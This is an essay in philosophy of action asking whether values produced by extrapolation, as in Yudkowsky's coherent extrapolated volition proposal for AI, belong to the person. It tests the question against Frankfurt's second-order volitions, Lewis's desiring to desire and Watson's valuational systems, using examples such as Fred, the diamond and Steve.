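# Which extrapolated values are a person's own: the tests of Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman

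## Extrapolated values and the question of whose they are

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what they would value under improved conditions, for example if they knew more, had reflected longer, or had a character closer to the one they wish they had. Moral philosophers have used the idea to explain what is right and what is good for someone. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied it to the question of what a machine far more intelligent than people should try to bring about. He proposed that the machine should act on the wishes that humanity's improved selves would agree on, and he called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

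An extrapolation can produce values that the person does not hold today and might not even understand. Someone who learns that a wiser version of himself would want something can reply that the wiser version is a different man with different wants. How good that reply is depends on what makes a value someone's own, which philosophers of action have debated for decades. Harry Frankfurt looks to the desires that a person wants to act on, Gary Watson to what the person judges worth pursuing, and Michael Bratman to the person's standing policies about what counts as a reason. Their accounts concern desires that people already have. CEV is a useful case for applying them to desires that people would have after extrapolation, because it relies heavily on people's wishes about themselves.

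### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with an example that distinguishes a person's decision from his volition. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks a helper for it, but the helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B Fred's volition. The helper could advise Fred to change his request, open both boxes in front of him, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, slip the diamond into A while Fred isn't looking, or let him take the empty box so that he chooses more carefully next time. Yudkowsky rules out only handing over A and considering the matter closed because Fred got what he asked for.

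He gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred gets box A. Fred would be happier with B. Fred would later wish he had chosen B. Fred wanted the box with the diamond all along, and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. The claim that he wanted the box with the diamond is about the actual Fred, and a helper only has to find the box that satisfies that want. The claim that he would have chosen B if he had known more is about a hypothetical Fred. Both claims lead to box B, because the informed Fred would choose it out of the same desire that led the actual Fred to choose A. This is also why people skip the extrapolation and simply say that Fred wants box B. But once an improved Fred has desires that the actual Fred lacks,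 nobody can appeal to what Fred wanted all along. Anyone who calls the result Fred's volition then has to rely on the hypothetical Fred and explain why he speaks for the actual one.

Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer from a people who have never heard of artificial intelligence, and supposes that someone consults Fred's volition about what code a safe and beneficial AI should run. Fred would need facts, whole academic disciplines, new skills, answers to moral questions he doesn't know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. His education would take years and could go differently on different runs, so the educated Freds would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Even so, Fred already has wishes that bear on the matter. He may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine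 that turned the solar system into paperclips.

Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for the procedure that leads from knowledge of Fred's brain to a statement of his volition, but he does not specify what it contains. He remarks that the label guarantees nothing, since someone could give the same name to a process that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves. The example is a joke, but a theory of extrapolated values still needs to identify which feature of the process makes the difference between extending Fred and replacing him.

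### The formula

CEV extrapolates the values of humankind as a whole. Yudkowsky defines it, in what he calls poetic terms, as the wish that people would have if a series of conditions held, and then explains each condition.

- "Knew more" covers mistakes of fact, as with the boxes.
- "Thought faster" covers poor reasoning. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, and after another week's thought would see a simpler way and prefer it. The clause also takes in thinking smarter, for instance with more neurons.
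- "Were more the people we wished we were" brings in character. Everyone, on this view, has parts of themselves that they would change if they could. Yudkowsky separates the human, which is what people are, from the humane, which is what people, being human, wish they were.
- "Had grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating the person someone would become alone in a padded cell. People shape one another, and the procedure should model that, especially the social forces that make people kinder.
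- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" tells the AI to leave options open wherever humanity's course still depends on decisions that nobody has made.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" deals with disagreement. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so that a strong, consistent preference in 10% of humanity might counter a minor, confused one in 60%.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" restricts the raw material to those desires and traits that a person would want the procedure to take into account.
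- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite itself or to give way to something else entirely.

Most of the controversy about CEV concerns how to combine different people's wishes. The question of whether extrapolated values are a person's own arises even for a single person, mainly from the clauses about the wished-for self and about which desires to count.

### Distance, muddle and spread

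Yudkowsky defines three quantities to track the different ways an extrapolation can go wrong. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in an extrapolated wish. For example, there may be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Fred's volition is also muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty.

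Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision has a distance of zero. A wish is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once it was explained. It is at medium distance if the person would need long education and argument, after which it would look obvious in hindsight. It is at long distance if the present self would find it incomprehensible.

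This scale has no place for a wish that the present self fully understands and rejects. Yudkowsky does consider that situation when the helper is another human. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people extrapolate one another unreliably and have an evolved taste for running other people's lives for their own good. (Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children.) He does not apply this rule to a superintelligent AI. In that case the immediate decision counts for something, but a future self's predictable horror may outweigh it despite the added distance. Distance therefore measures how far the present self is from following the reasoning, and a person's refusal gets no separate weight once they have followed it.

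### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about the wished-for self with the example that matters most for ownership. In a brief first version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously holds that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky would not say that murdering Steve on Fred's behalf helps Fred. He adds that he would refuse to do it anyway, on his own moral grounds, and that he is asking only whether the murder, taken in isolation, would help Fred.

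In the full version, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts other people and that someone needs to stop him. Yudkowsky then supposes that an observer can look inside Fred's mind, which no human helper can do. Fred professes to believe that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who will hate nobody. Such beings are a myth of Fred's people, as he will eventually realise, but the observer predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will survive the discovery and grow stronger over the years. The history of Fred's mind shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the talk of protecting others is rationalisation. The observer also works out that if Fred's hatred diminished, he would repudiate the desire to kill Steve and be horrified by his earlier self.

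Yudkowsky concludes, at medium distance, that Fred's volition does not include the killing. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would put this conclusion at short distance, because they would see Fred's regret after losing his hatred the way they now see his regret on learning that the diamond was in box B.

Several kinds of evidence support this verdict. Fred already believes what he does about hatred, and hopes to outgrow it, when he decides to kill. The real cause of his decision is also a present fact, though he hides it from himself. The repudiation comes from a later Fred, or a merely possible one. Because all this evidence agrees in the story, a reader can accept the verdict without deciding which piece justifies it.

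Fred might reach part of the verdict without any change in his character. If he came to see that hatred was his real reason, and still believed that hatred never justifies killing, his own principle would require him to give up the plan. "Knew more" would then be enough. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and other editors, has a gentler example in which someone campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of the goodness of their heart, but changes their mind after a printout of their own emotions shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. But Fred might instead decide that his hatred is justified and drop the principle.

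To exclude that outcome, the procedure has to weaken Fred's hatred. This makes the comparison with the diamond doubtful, because weakening his hatred changes his desires, while learning where the diamond is does not. A procedure could instead weaken his scruple and leave the hatred, and that Fred might feel contempt for his earlier hesitation. Each altered Fred would repudiate the other, so we cannot use predicted regret to decide which of them speaks for the Fred who has made up his mind to kill Steve. The reason to favour the gentler one is that Fred already disapproves of hatred as a motive and hopes to be rid of it. The whole verdict therefore depends on the authority of Fred's wishes about himself.

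### Three jobs for wishes about oneself

Such wishes enter CEV at three points, and a theory of ownership might support them at one point and not at another.

They filter the input. Yudkowsky wants the AI to settle the question "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before it works out what Fred's extrapolated volition wants. A desire that fails the test no longer counts, while Fred himself stays as he is. The test is harder to apply than it looks. If someone put the question to Fred about Steve today, he would say yes, because he thinks of his desire as a wish to stop a dangerous man. He would strike it out only after learning that it came from hatred. Some improvement of Fred has to come before the filter, then, although the filter is there to decide what goes into the improvement. (The order of evaluation is a problem of its own, with its own proposed solution.)

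They also set the direction of change. If programmers decided to extrapolate people's compassion and ignore their hatred, Yudkowsky argues, that choice would itself come from a human judgement. He would rather have the AI extrapolate from people's capacity to make such judgements than build in one group's conclusions. He treats "wiser" in the same way. At the start, the AI can use only the person's own judgement of wisdom to decide which direction to extrapolate in.

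The filter strikes one desire from the record but leaves Fred hateful. Extrapolating him towards the person he wishes to be changes him more, because that Fred doesn't hate and may answer many other questions differently. Yudkowsky points out that uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect hundreds or millions of later decisions, and so increase spread. Extrapolating towards a wished-for self can also reduce spread, since someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

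What an AI may do with the result still needs limits. Extrapolating the wish to be better can add so much distance that the extrapolated self is too alien for the present self to understand. Yudkowsky imagines that distant future selves have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody today can grasp. This may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Distance and spread should weaken the case for making people do something much faster than they weaken the case for stopping them. This limit depends on what the present self can understand, so it applies even if the person has no view about how far an AI should go on their behalf.

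It is also the least secure part of the proposal. Two days after writing the paper, Yudkowsky concluded that he had confused describing a pleasant world to live in with describing the starting procedure by which humanity would choose its world. He moved the rules about influence to the description of a pleasant world. He wrote that they might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they did not make it too hard for people to agree on better rules. He kept the filter and the direction of change, which belong to the definition of extrapolated volition itself.

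### Where the proposal stands

Yudkowsky proposes CEV as a goal for a later AI rather than the first advanced one. According to Arbital, the first should carry out limited tasks, and a project might agree on CEV for its second if its developers are extremely confident that they can align a system with a very complicated target. A system that pursued CEV would have an open-ended mission, its goal would involve recursion, and even a phrase like "know more" seems to have values built into it. In a signed 2023 note, Yudkowsky went further and wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans at their present level of intelligence to try to implement, even with a long time to deliberate. He was responding to a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in one scheme for combining people's wishes. The flaw would let a small minority who truly wanted to harm everyone else extract enormous concessions.

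Yudkowsky has not abandoned the idea. He and Nate Soares call CEV their own attempt at an answer in *Aligned to whom?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Their restatement of CEV keeps the appeal to the self a person wishes to be. They also call the topic a distraction for now, because nobody can yet reliably give an AI any particular goal and their priority is to stop the race to build superintelligence. Others doubt CEV's premises. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes CEV as making rather strong assumptions about convergence and coherence. LessWrong's overview *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which its editors revised in April 2026, lists as the main problems that CEV is difficult to implement and that human values may not converge.

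According to the LessWrong overview, people now often use "CEV" for what an idealised version of one person would want, with no AI involved. Habryka (2026) uses it this way in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He argues that much of what looks like evil in an autocrat comes from the pressure to stay in power, and that Putin, freed from that pressure and given time to grow wiser, would probably want a world of flourishing people. Several commenters disagreed. One thought that a desire to be cruel may be an ordinary human value that survives reflection, and that Putin controlling a powerful AI would be worse in expectation than human extinction. The debate is about whether the extrapolated values would be good, and hardly anyone asks whether they would still be Putin's. Habryka's argument depends on this, because it assumes that Putin's cruelty comes from his position while his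 fondness for friends and beauty is his own.

### Ownership and its neighbours

A person owns a value when it is truly theirs, rather than merely occurring in them or being ascribed to them by someone else. Fred's repressed desire to murder Steve merely occurs in him, while a preference that someone reads off a potted plant's leaves is only ascribed to Fred. Extrapolated values could fail to be a person's own in either way, because the procedure starts from whatever occurs in the person and ends with an outside party announcing values on their behalf.

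Whether a value is a person's own is a separate question from whether it is correct. If a man hated Steve, approved of his hatred and had no wish to lose it, his desire to kill Steve would be as much his own as a desire can be, and it would still be wrong. The two questions are closest in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which sets out a theory on which what is right for a given person at a given time is whatever extrapolating that person would yield. Ownership still has to be settled first, because the theory needs an account of which changes count as extrapolating someone. On this theory, a pill that makes people want to murder children does not make murder right, and a moving pattern of pixels that hacks the brain is not an argument. Arbital distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change minds by conditions that people would themselves endorse,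 and so relies on the present person's attitudes, much as in Fred's case.

Ownership is also different from being good for the person. In an Arbital example, someone picks pepperoni for a vegetarian's pizza because it would taste best to the vegetarian. The vegetarian might enjoy it most, but it would still be a poor way to help. The example only separates ownership from enjoyment, because a philosopher who thinks a good life includes living by one's convictions will say that the pepperoni is bad for the vegetarian too. But the four descriptions of Fred's mistake with the boxes already mixed the two ideas, since one of them was that he would be happier with box B.

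A value can be a person's own without anyone else having the right to impose it on them. A friend may correctly believe that Fred, at his best, would want to stop drinking, and still have no right to lock up his bottles. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to respect people's choices within their own purview, even when those people put themselves at some risk. If someone is set on a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude may express concern, but the decision belongs to that person. Conversely, Fred's neighbours may stop him from killing Steve whether or not his volition includes the killing, because Steve has a claim on them. Yudkowsky writes that his own proposal, CEV, has no moral authority, and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

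The alienation worry is that a person's extrapolated self may be a stranger to them. Suppose the AI truthfully reports what Fred would want after centuries of learning and self-improvement, and the present Fred finds nothing of himself in it. A chain of small changes may connect the two, but such a chain could connect Fred to almost anyone. If the AI then acts on those wishes in Fred's name, he is living under somebody else's rule, even if that somebody used to be him. The stranger may not even wish him well. A commenter on Arbital recalls the philosopher Sobel's objection to theories that define a person's good by the advice of an ideally informed self, which is that this adviser might find the person's life so poor compared with its own that it would recommend death. Yudkowsky counts it as an advantage of CEV that humanity never hands its destiny to an external god, but if the alienation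 worry is sound, an extrapolated self could be just as external.

The natural reply is to anchor the extrapolation in the self Fred wishes to be, since he could hardly complain about turning into the person he hoped to become. This assumes that Fred's hopes about himself are more truly his than the traits he hopes to lose. Arbital notes in a parenthesis that extrapolation includes greater self-knowledge and, to some degree, greater self-control, which prompts questions about "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts". It seems obvious that Fred's principle should govern his hatred. But if his hatred overpowered his principle, one part of Fred would still be controlling another, and the only reason people don't call that self-control is that they already side with the principle. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman each offer a reason for taking that side that does not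 depend on the principle being right.

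## Frankfurt: wanting to be moved by a desire

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt sided with some of a person's desires against others because, he argued, people take sides among their own desires and so make some of them more fully theirs. Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in *Free Will* alongside his own reply. Frankfurt was writing about free will and what separates persons from other creatures, and he didn't discuss extrapolation. Anyone who wants to sort extrapolated values with his account therefore has to settle several questions that he had no reason to settle.

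### Desires and the will

Frankfurt uses "want" and "desire" interchangeably, and very broadly. In his sense, a person can want to do something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that they want to, or while sincerely believing that they don't. They can also want to do it and want to refrain. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. People have many of these at once, and most of them don't lead to action.

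Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would do so if he acted. A person's will can differ from what he intends. A student may firmly intend to study all evening but go to the pub because his desire for company is stronger. His will is then the desire for company.

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what craving the drug was like. He wants to want the drug, with a real craving that would incline him to some degree to take it, because the sensations alone wouldn't teach him what he hopes to learn. He doesn't want to take the drug, though, and may sensibly arrange things so that he can't get any. His wish for a craving doesn't show that he already has a faint desire for the drug, and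 a dose given to him today might satisfy none of his desires.

A man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to be what drives him when he sits down at his desk. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire that a certain desire be one's will. He adds that a second-order volition, unlike the physician's wish, requires the person to have the first-order desire already. Nobody can coherently want his desire to concentrate to move him to act if he has no such desire.

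For Frankfurt, a person is a creature with second-order volitions. A creature that has desires but no second-order volitions is a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can be wanton about some things or at some times. A wanton may be intelligent and may deliberate at length about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether he would rather be moved by a different desire.

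### Three addicts

Frankfurt imagines three men with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the craving. The unwilling addict hates his condition and tries everything to overcome it, but always gives in. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain from taking it, and his second-order volition is that the desire to refrain should be the one he acts on. Frankfurt grants that both desires are literally his. But by taking sides, the addict makes the desire to refrain "more truly his own" and withdraws from the desire for the drug. This is why he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to take the drug is not his.

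The wanton addict may have the same conflict as the unwilling addict between wanting the drug and wanting to refrain. Whichever desire wins, he will be partly dissatisfied, but he has no stake in which one does. Frankfurt won't call him neutral, since a neutral person has looked at both sides and found them equally acceptable.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to revive it. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him even if he didn't want it to. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, and that by wanting the craving to move him he has made it his own.

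A desire's history and quality matter very little to ownership of this kind. The willing addict's craving counts as his own, even though it comes from a chemical dependency that he couldn't shake off if he tried and is probably bad for him. Frankfurt notes that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without taking up a moral point of view, and that nothing essential restricts the grounds on which people form them. They are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. This might appeal to an AI designer, who wouldn't have to decide which human desires are decent enough to count. But whether a desire is the person's own then depends on one more preference. Watson objected that a higher-order desire has no special authority unless the person identifies with that desire too, while Frankfurt thought that a decisive commitment leaves no further question open.

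### Three versions of the test

Frankfurt's account applies naturally to extrapolated values: an extrapolated value is a person's own if the person has a second-order volition to be moved by it. This volition has to belong to the present self. If the extrapolated self's volitions were enough, any extrapolated self satisfied with its own desires would pass the test, however different it was from the present person. A procedure could turn the unwilling addict into a willing one, and his new satisfaction would count as showing what he had wanted.

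There are three ways to specify what the present self must contribute. Suppose the extrapolation attributes to a person a desire to give away most of her money.

- **Actual volition:** she wants, today, that this desire be the one that moves her.
- **Volition on learning:** she would want this if someone told her about the desire and what lies behind it, her character being otherwise what it is now.
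- **No rejection:** she has no second-order volition against being moved by the desire.

Requiring an actual second-order volition is a strict test, because a person can have one only in favour of a desire she already has. An extrapolation that had to pass this test could confirm or discard her existing desires but never add one. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, asked about an AI's code, would have almost nothing to contribute.

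Frankfurt mentions a possible exception. A man admires someone so extravagantly that he wants to be moved by whatever moves her, without knowing what that is. He may not share her desires. Frankfurt doesn't decide whether this is a counterexample to his claim. The case matters for extrapolation because a person who says "let me be moved by whatever my wiser self would want" is in the admirer's position. If that wish counts as a second-order volition, it covers every value the extrapolation could produce.

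It would also be a very weak kind of ownership. The admirer's only tie to any particular desire of hers is his high opinion of her, and if he found out that she was moved by spite, he would probably stop wanting to be moved by whatever moves her. A general volition like this explains why a person might defer to an extrapolated self, but to say that the resulting values are his own, we would want to know how he would react on seeing them.

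Volition on learning supplies that reaction and allows for new values, but only if the amount learned is small. If the learning includes ten years of education and a change of temperament, the approval comes from the contented stranger again, not the present self.

Requiring only that a person not reject a value is the most permissive of the three. A wanton rejects nothing, so every value would count as his, including any that somebody invented for him. Ordinary people would be in much the same position with most of the values an extrapolation might attribute to them, because they have never considered them. The absence of an objection may be a good reason to let someone keep a desire he already has, but it is a poor reason to credit him with a new one.

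### Fred's hatred again

If someone asked Fred whether he wants his desire to kill Steve to be the one that moves him, he would sincerely say yes, because he believes he is protecting others. Frankfurt identifies first-order desires by the action the person wants to do. On that basis, Fred has an actual volition in favour of the killing, so the desire is his own.

Fred is wrong about which desire he is backing, though. He wants his concern for Steve's victims to move him, but that concern is either missing or too weak to do so. Frankfurt allows that people can be mistaken about their own desires. If we identify a desire by its motive as well as its object, then nothing in Fred supports the hateful desire, and his belief that hatred never justifies killing counts against it. The verdict on actual volition therefore depends on how finely we describe desires, and Frankfurt's definitions, as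 they stand, favour the coarser description, on which the killing passes.

The test of volition on learning does better, because Fred would turn against the desire, by his own principle, once he saw that it came from hatred. If he gave up the principle instead, he would resemble the willing addict. He would know what drove him and be glad of it, and the desire would pass the test.

If a desire is a person's own as long as he doesn't reject it, we need to know what counts as rejecting it. Fred has nothing against the desire as he understands it, but he objects to being moved by hatred, and this desire is hatred. It seems better to count such general objections as rejection. Otherwise a person could make a desire his own by hiding it from himself, and the other Fred, who represses his wish to murder Steve, would own that wish because he represses it.

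Even if Fred withdraws from his hatred, it doesn't follow that a desire to spare Steve is his own. The unwilling addict has two desires and backs one of them. Yudkowsky's story gives Fred a hatred, a principle and a hope, but doesn't mention a wish for Steve to live. Fred can disown the hatred through a second-order volition, but if the extrapolated Fred has come to care about Steve, the present Fred would have to adopt that care on hearing of it for it to be his own.

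### Wishing to be someone else

CEV relies on "the person we wish we were", but people wish for many things about themselves without having any second-order volition. Some of these wishes are idle, such as Fred's hope of becoming a celestial being of pure energy. Someone may wish she were a saint and have no intention of letting saintly desires govern what she does next week. Frankfurt's volitions concern the desire that moves a person when he acts, whereas a wish may have no connection to action.

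People also wish they were braver, funnier, more patient or better at mathematics. These are traits and abilities rather than desires, so a wish for one of them is not a second-order desire, but granting it would change what the person wants. A woman who wishes for a musical ear and gets one may come to care more about string quartets than about most of her friends, though when she made the wish she had no view about how much to care about her friends.

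A person can also wish for a desire that he doesn't want to act on, so the self he wishes for can conflict with his second-order volitions. Frankfurt's physician is an example. His only present desire about the drug is to leave it alone. He wishes that he craved it, but he wants the desire to abstain to go on deciding what he does. Suppose an AI extrapolates him towards the person he wishes he were. That person understands his patients, is better at his job and wants the drug, so if the AI then asks what he would value, the drug is among his wants. Perhaps, after some months of craving, he comes to like it and no longer minds giving in. He is then a willing addict, with a second-order volition in favour of the drug, and he became one through something that the physician sincerely wished for. But the present physician doesn't want to act on the craving, and he locked the drug cabinet beforehand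 to stop himself from doing so.

A defender of CEV can reply that the AI has misread the wish. The physician wished to crave the drug *and* abstain, so the extrapolation should have stopped there. This reply is right, but it relies on his second-order volition to interpret the wish. If the AI had known only that he wished for the craving, it could not have known where to stop.

There is a similar gap when people want to be without a desire. The philosopher Greenspan, recalling her years as a smoker, writes that her only objection to being a smoker was that it involved smoking. She would have been content to give up the habit and keep the craving. Frankfurt's account describes her case exactly, since she wanted the craving not to be her will. An extrapolation that turned her into someone who had never wanted a cigarette would have changed more about her than she objected to.

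In one respect, however, the wish is a better test than the volition. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work. He wants to want to work, finds that wanting this doesn't produce the motivation, and conditions himself until he has it. The paper suggests that most people would call his new desire authentic. But before the conditioning, Hansel had no motivation to work for a second-order volition to support, so he would fail the actual-volition test even while he was planning his own character with unusual care.

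Hansel and the physician both want a desire that they lack, but only Hansel wants it to move him once he has it. This suggests that an extrapolation may follow a person's wish for a desire only if the person also wants to act on that desire, since otherwise the desire isn't a candidate for being the person's own. CEV's wording contains no such restriction. Its separate filter, whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition, comes closer, but it concerns what the AI should take into account, not what should move Fred. A father may want partiality towards his own children to move him and still want an AI that acts for everybody to leave it out.

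### Lewis on desiring to desire

David Lewis had already combined a hierarchical account of valuing with an idealised one in his paper for the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. In the 1999 reprint, he lists the questions this leaves open, including what the attitude of valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

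Lewis answers that valuing is desiring to desire. He rules out plain desire with the example of an addict who longs for his high and hates himself for it. Although this addict doesn't desire sobriety, he values it because he desires to desire it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, by contrast, has a first-order desire to refrain and sides with it. In Lewis's sense, someone can value a thing before having any first-order desire for it, so Hansel already valued his work while he was still staring out of the window.

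Lewis's ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with a thing. If a person has only a dim idea of what a life without loyalties would be like, his attitude toward it counts for little. If he imagines that life as vividly and thoroughly as a human being can, and then desires to desire it, Lewis counts it as a value. Lewis applies this to a "we", but a test of ownership has to apply to a single person, so a value is Fred's if he would desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible.

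Lewis knew that the first half of this had a bad reputation. Pigden recounts in *Desiring to Desire* that before presenting the paper, Lewis joked that he was the person G. E. Moore had warned his audience against. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore called the definition of "good" as what we desire to desire one of the more plausible of its kind, but rejected it because we can still wonder whether what we desire to desire is good. He didn't say whose definition it was, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy*, it was Bertrand Russell's. The objection has less force against an account of ownership, because a man can wonder whether what he desires to desire is good and still have no doubt that it is what he himself stands for.

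Lewis adds to Frankfurt's account a requirement that people know what they are endorsing. Frankfurt accepts second-order volitions even from someone who has never thought about what he is committing himself to. Lewis improves the endorsement through imagination alone, without making the person more intelligent or giving him a better character, and the verdict still depends on the person's own preferences. In his paper on rightness in the same symposium, Smith holds that an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with certain principles of reason. This definition does not involve second-order desires and depends mostly on the principles. For someone worried that extrapolation replaces people with better ones, Lewis's idealisation is more modest than Smith's.

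Fred can imagine Steve's death in every detail without learning why he wants it, because imaginative acquaintance tells him about the thing he values, and his mistake is about himself. If he still hated Steve, a vivid picture of Steve dead might please him more than a vague one did. The printout of his emotions would help him more than any amount of imagining.

The physician is also a problem for Lewis's definition. He desires to desire the drug, so on the plainest reading he values taking it. One can reply that to value a thing is to want the desire for its own sake, and that he wants the craving only as a means to understanding his patients. This reply handles the physician but leaves out the person's view about what he should actually do, which Frankfurt's volitions supplied. Someone might want a taste for danger for its own sake, because he thinks it a fine trait, and still want to act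 on caution when deciding whether to climb a cliff.

Imagining an experience fully can also change the person who does it. A man who imagines the drug's euphoria thoroughly enough may start to crave it, and then to approve of the craving. Perhaps he has seen clearly something he had undervalued, or perhaps the imagining has affected him as the drug would have. Lewis's definition treats the two cases alike, because it counts only what he desires to desire at the end and not his earlier reluctance. It also doesn't protect the dispositions he began with. Lewis admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had been differently disposed. For a single person the implication is hard to avoid. If somebody else had given Fred a taste for cruelty that full imagining only strengthened, cruelty would be among Fred's own values.

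## Watson: what a person judges worth pursuing

Frankfurt's account is based on which desires people want to be moved by. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) focuses instead on what they think worth doing. Like Frankfurt, he wants to explain how some of a person's desires can be more truly theirs than others. He also wants to explain how someone, such as a kleptomaniac, can act intentionally but not freely. His answer to both is that people are sometimes moved by desires that don't come from their own judgement of what is good.

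### Wanting and valuing

What a person "most wants" can mean the desire that moves him to act or the thing he ranks highest. Watson holds that these can differ because, as Plato thought, judgement is itself a source of motivation. He explains this with decision theory, in which a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability that an action will bring the outcome about, and chooses the action with the highest total. For David Hume, reason supplies the probabilities and calculates the totals, while for Plato it also supplies the values.

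Thinking something good brings a desire for it, but people can also desire things they don't think good at all. Watson describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The mother sees no value in drowning the child, not even a small value outweighed by the value of sparing it. The same can be true of a lasting desire. A man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil believes he loses nothing by abstaining, whereas someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life may think he is giving up something good.

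Watson sorts desires by their source rather than their object. A person may want to eat because she is hungry or because she wants to be well nourished. A desire that sounds like a principle may still not express a person's values. A man brought up to think divorce always wrong may still recoil from it when he no longer sees any justification for staying married. His aversion, like hunger, is then independent of his judgement.

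For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, define "the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He admits that few people have a worked-out conception of such a life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs and probability estimates, yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two largely overlap, because something that never inclined her to act wouldn't be one of her values.

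On Watson's account, someone deciding what to do usually asks which course of action is most worth taking, not which of her desires should move her. She may settle on a course she had never wanted to take before. Her reasons for taking it are then also reasons for wanting to be moved to take it, so her second-order volition follows from her judgment about what to do. She can therefore come to value something new, which the strict version of Frankfurt's test ruled out.

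### Correcting the beliefs

The definition suits extrapolation because it separates a person's values from her factual beliefs. An AI could hold her valuational system fixed, replace her false beliefs with true ones, and work out what she would then judge best.

Suppose a woman gives her year's savings to a charity that digs wells, because she wants to protect children from the diseases in dirty water. On her scale, protecting one child is worth 100 and the family holiday she gives up is worth 10. She believes her gift has a 30% chance of protecting a child, so she values it at 30. In fact most of the wells break down within months, nobody repairs them, and the chance is 2%. Once she knows this, she values the gift at 2, less than the holiday. If another charity, which treats water with chlorine, offers a 20% chance, a gift to it is worth 20, so by her own values it is better than both the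 holiday and the gift to the first charity.

She might be upset to hear this, but she could hardly complain that the answer expressed somebody else's values, because only the probabilities have changed. The case is like Fred and the diamond, except that the donor keeps a whole ranking instead of one desire, and a ranking can yield conclusions about things she has never considered.

The method works only if the AI has found the right ends. If it records that she values supporting this particular charity, no fact about wells will count against the gift. Perhaps her late father helped to found the charity, and that is part of why she gives. Watson's definition at least points to what she would defend in a cool moment. She might say that loyalty to her father matters to her, in which case the AI should give it a weight of its own. Or she might see it as a habit she has no reason to keep.

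### Changing the values

Longer reflection may change the ranking itself. After ten years of reading and arguing about ethics, the donor may think that the holiday is worth 1 rather than 10, or that the suffering of farmed animals, which was not on her scale before, matters as much as that of children. This valuational system is the later woman's own, but Watson's definition doesn't settle whether it is also the present woman's, because he defines a person's system at a time and gives no rule for following it through changes.

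One of Watson's remarks suggests a test for whether a revision to a person's values is her own. He says that her valuational system is her standpoint and that she can't coherently disown all of it at once, because she can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. A revision might therefore count as hers if values that she already holds and keeps support it. If the donor already thought that suffering matters no matter who suffers, she could start counting animals, and the change could still be her own.

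This would exclude changes with no basis in what she values now, such as the effects of a blow to the head, but it allows many others. Someone who values both impartiality and loyalty to her family could weaken her loyalty for the sake of impartiality, or decide out of loyalty that impartiality is a cold ideal and weaken that instead. Her current values support both changes. Changes of weight are harder still to judge, because if the holiday drops from 10 to 1, she still thinks holidays are good and hasn't disowned anything.

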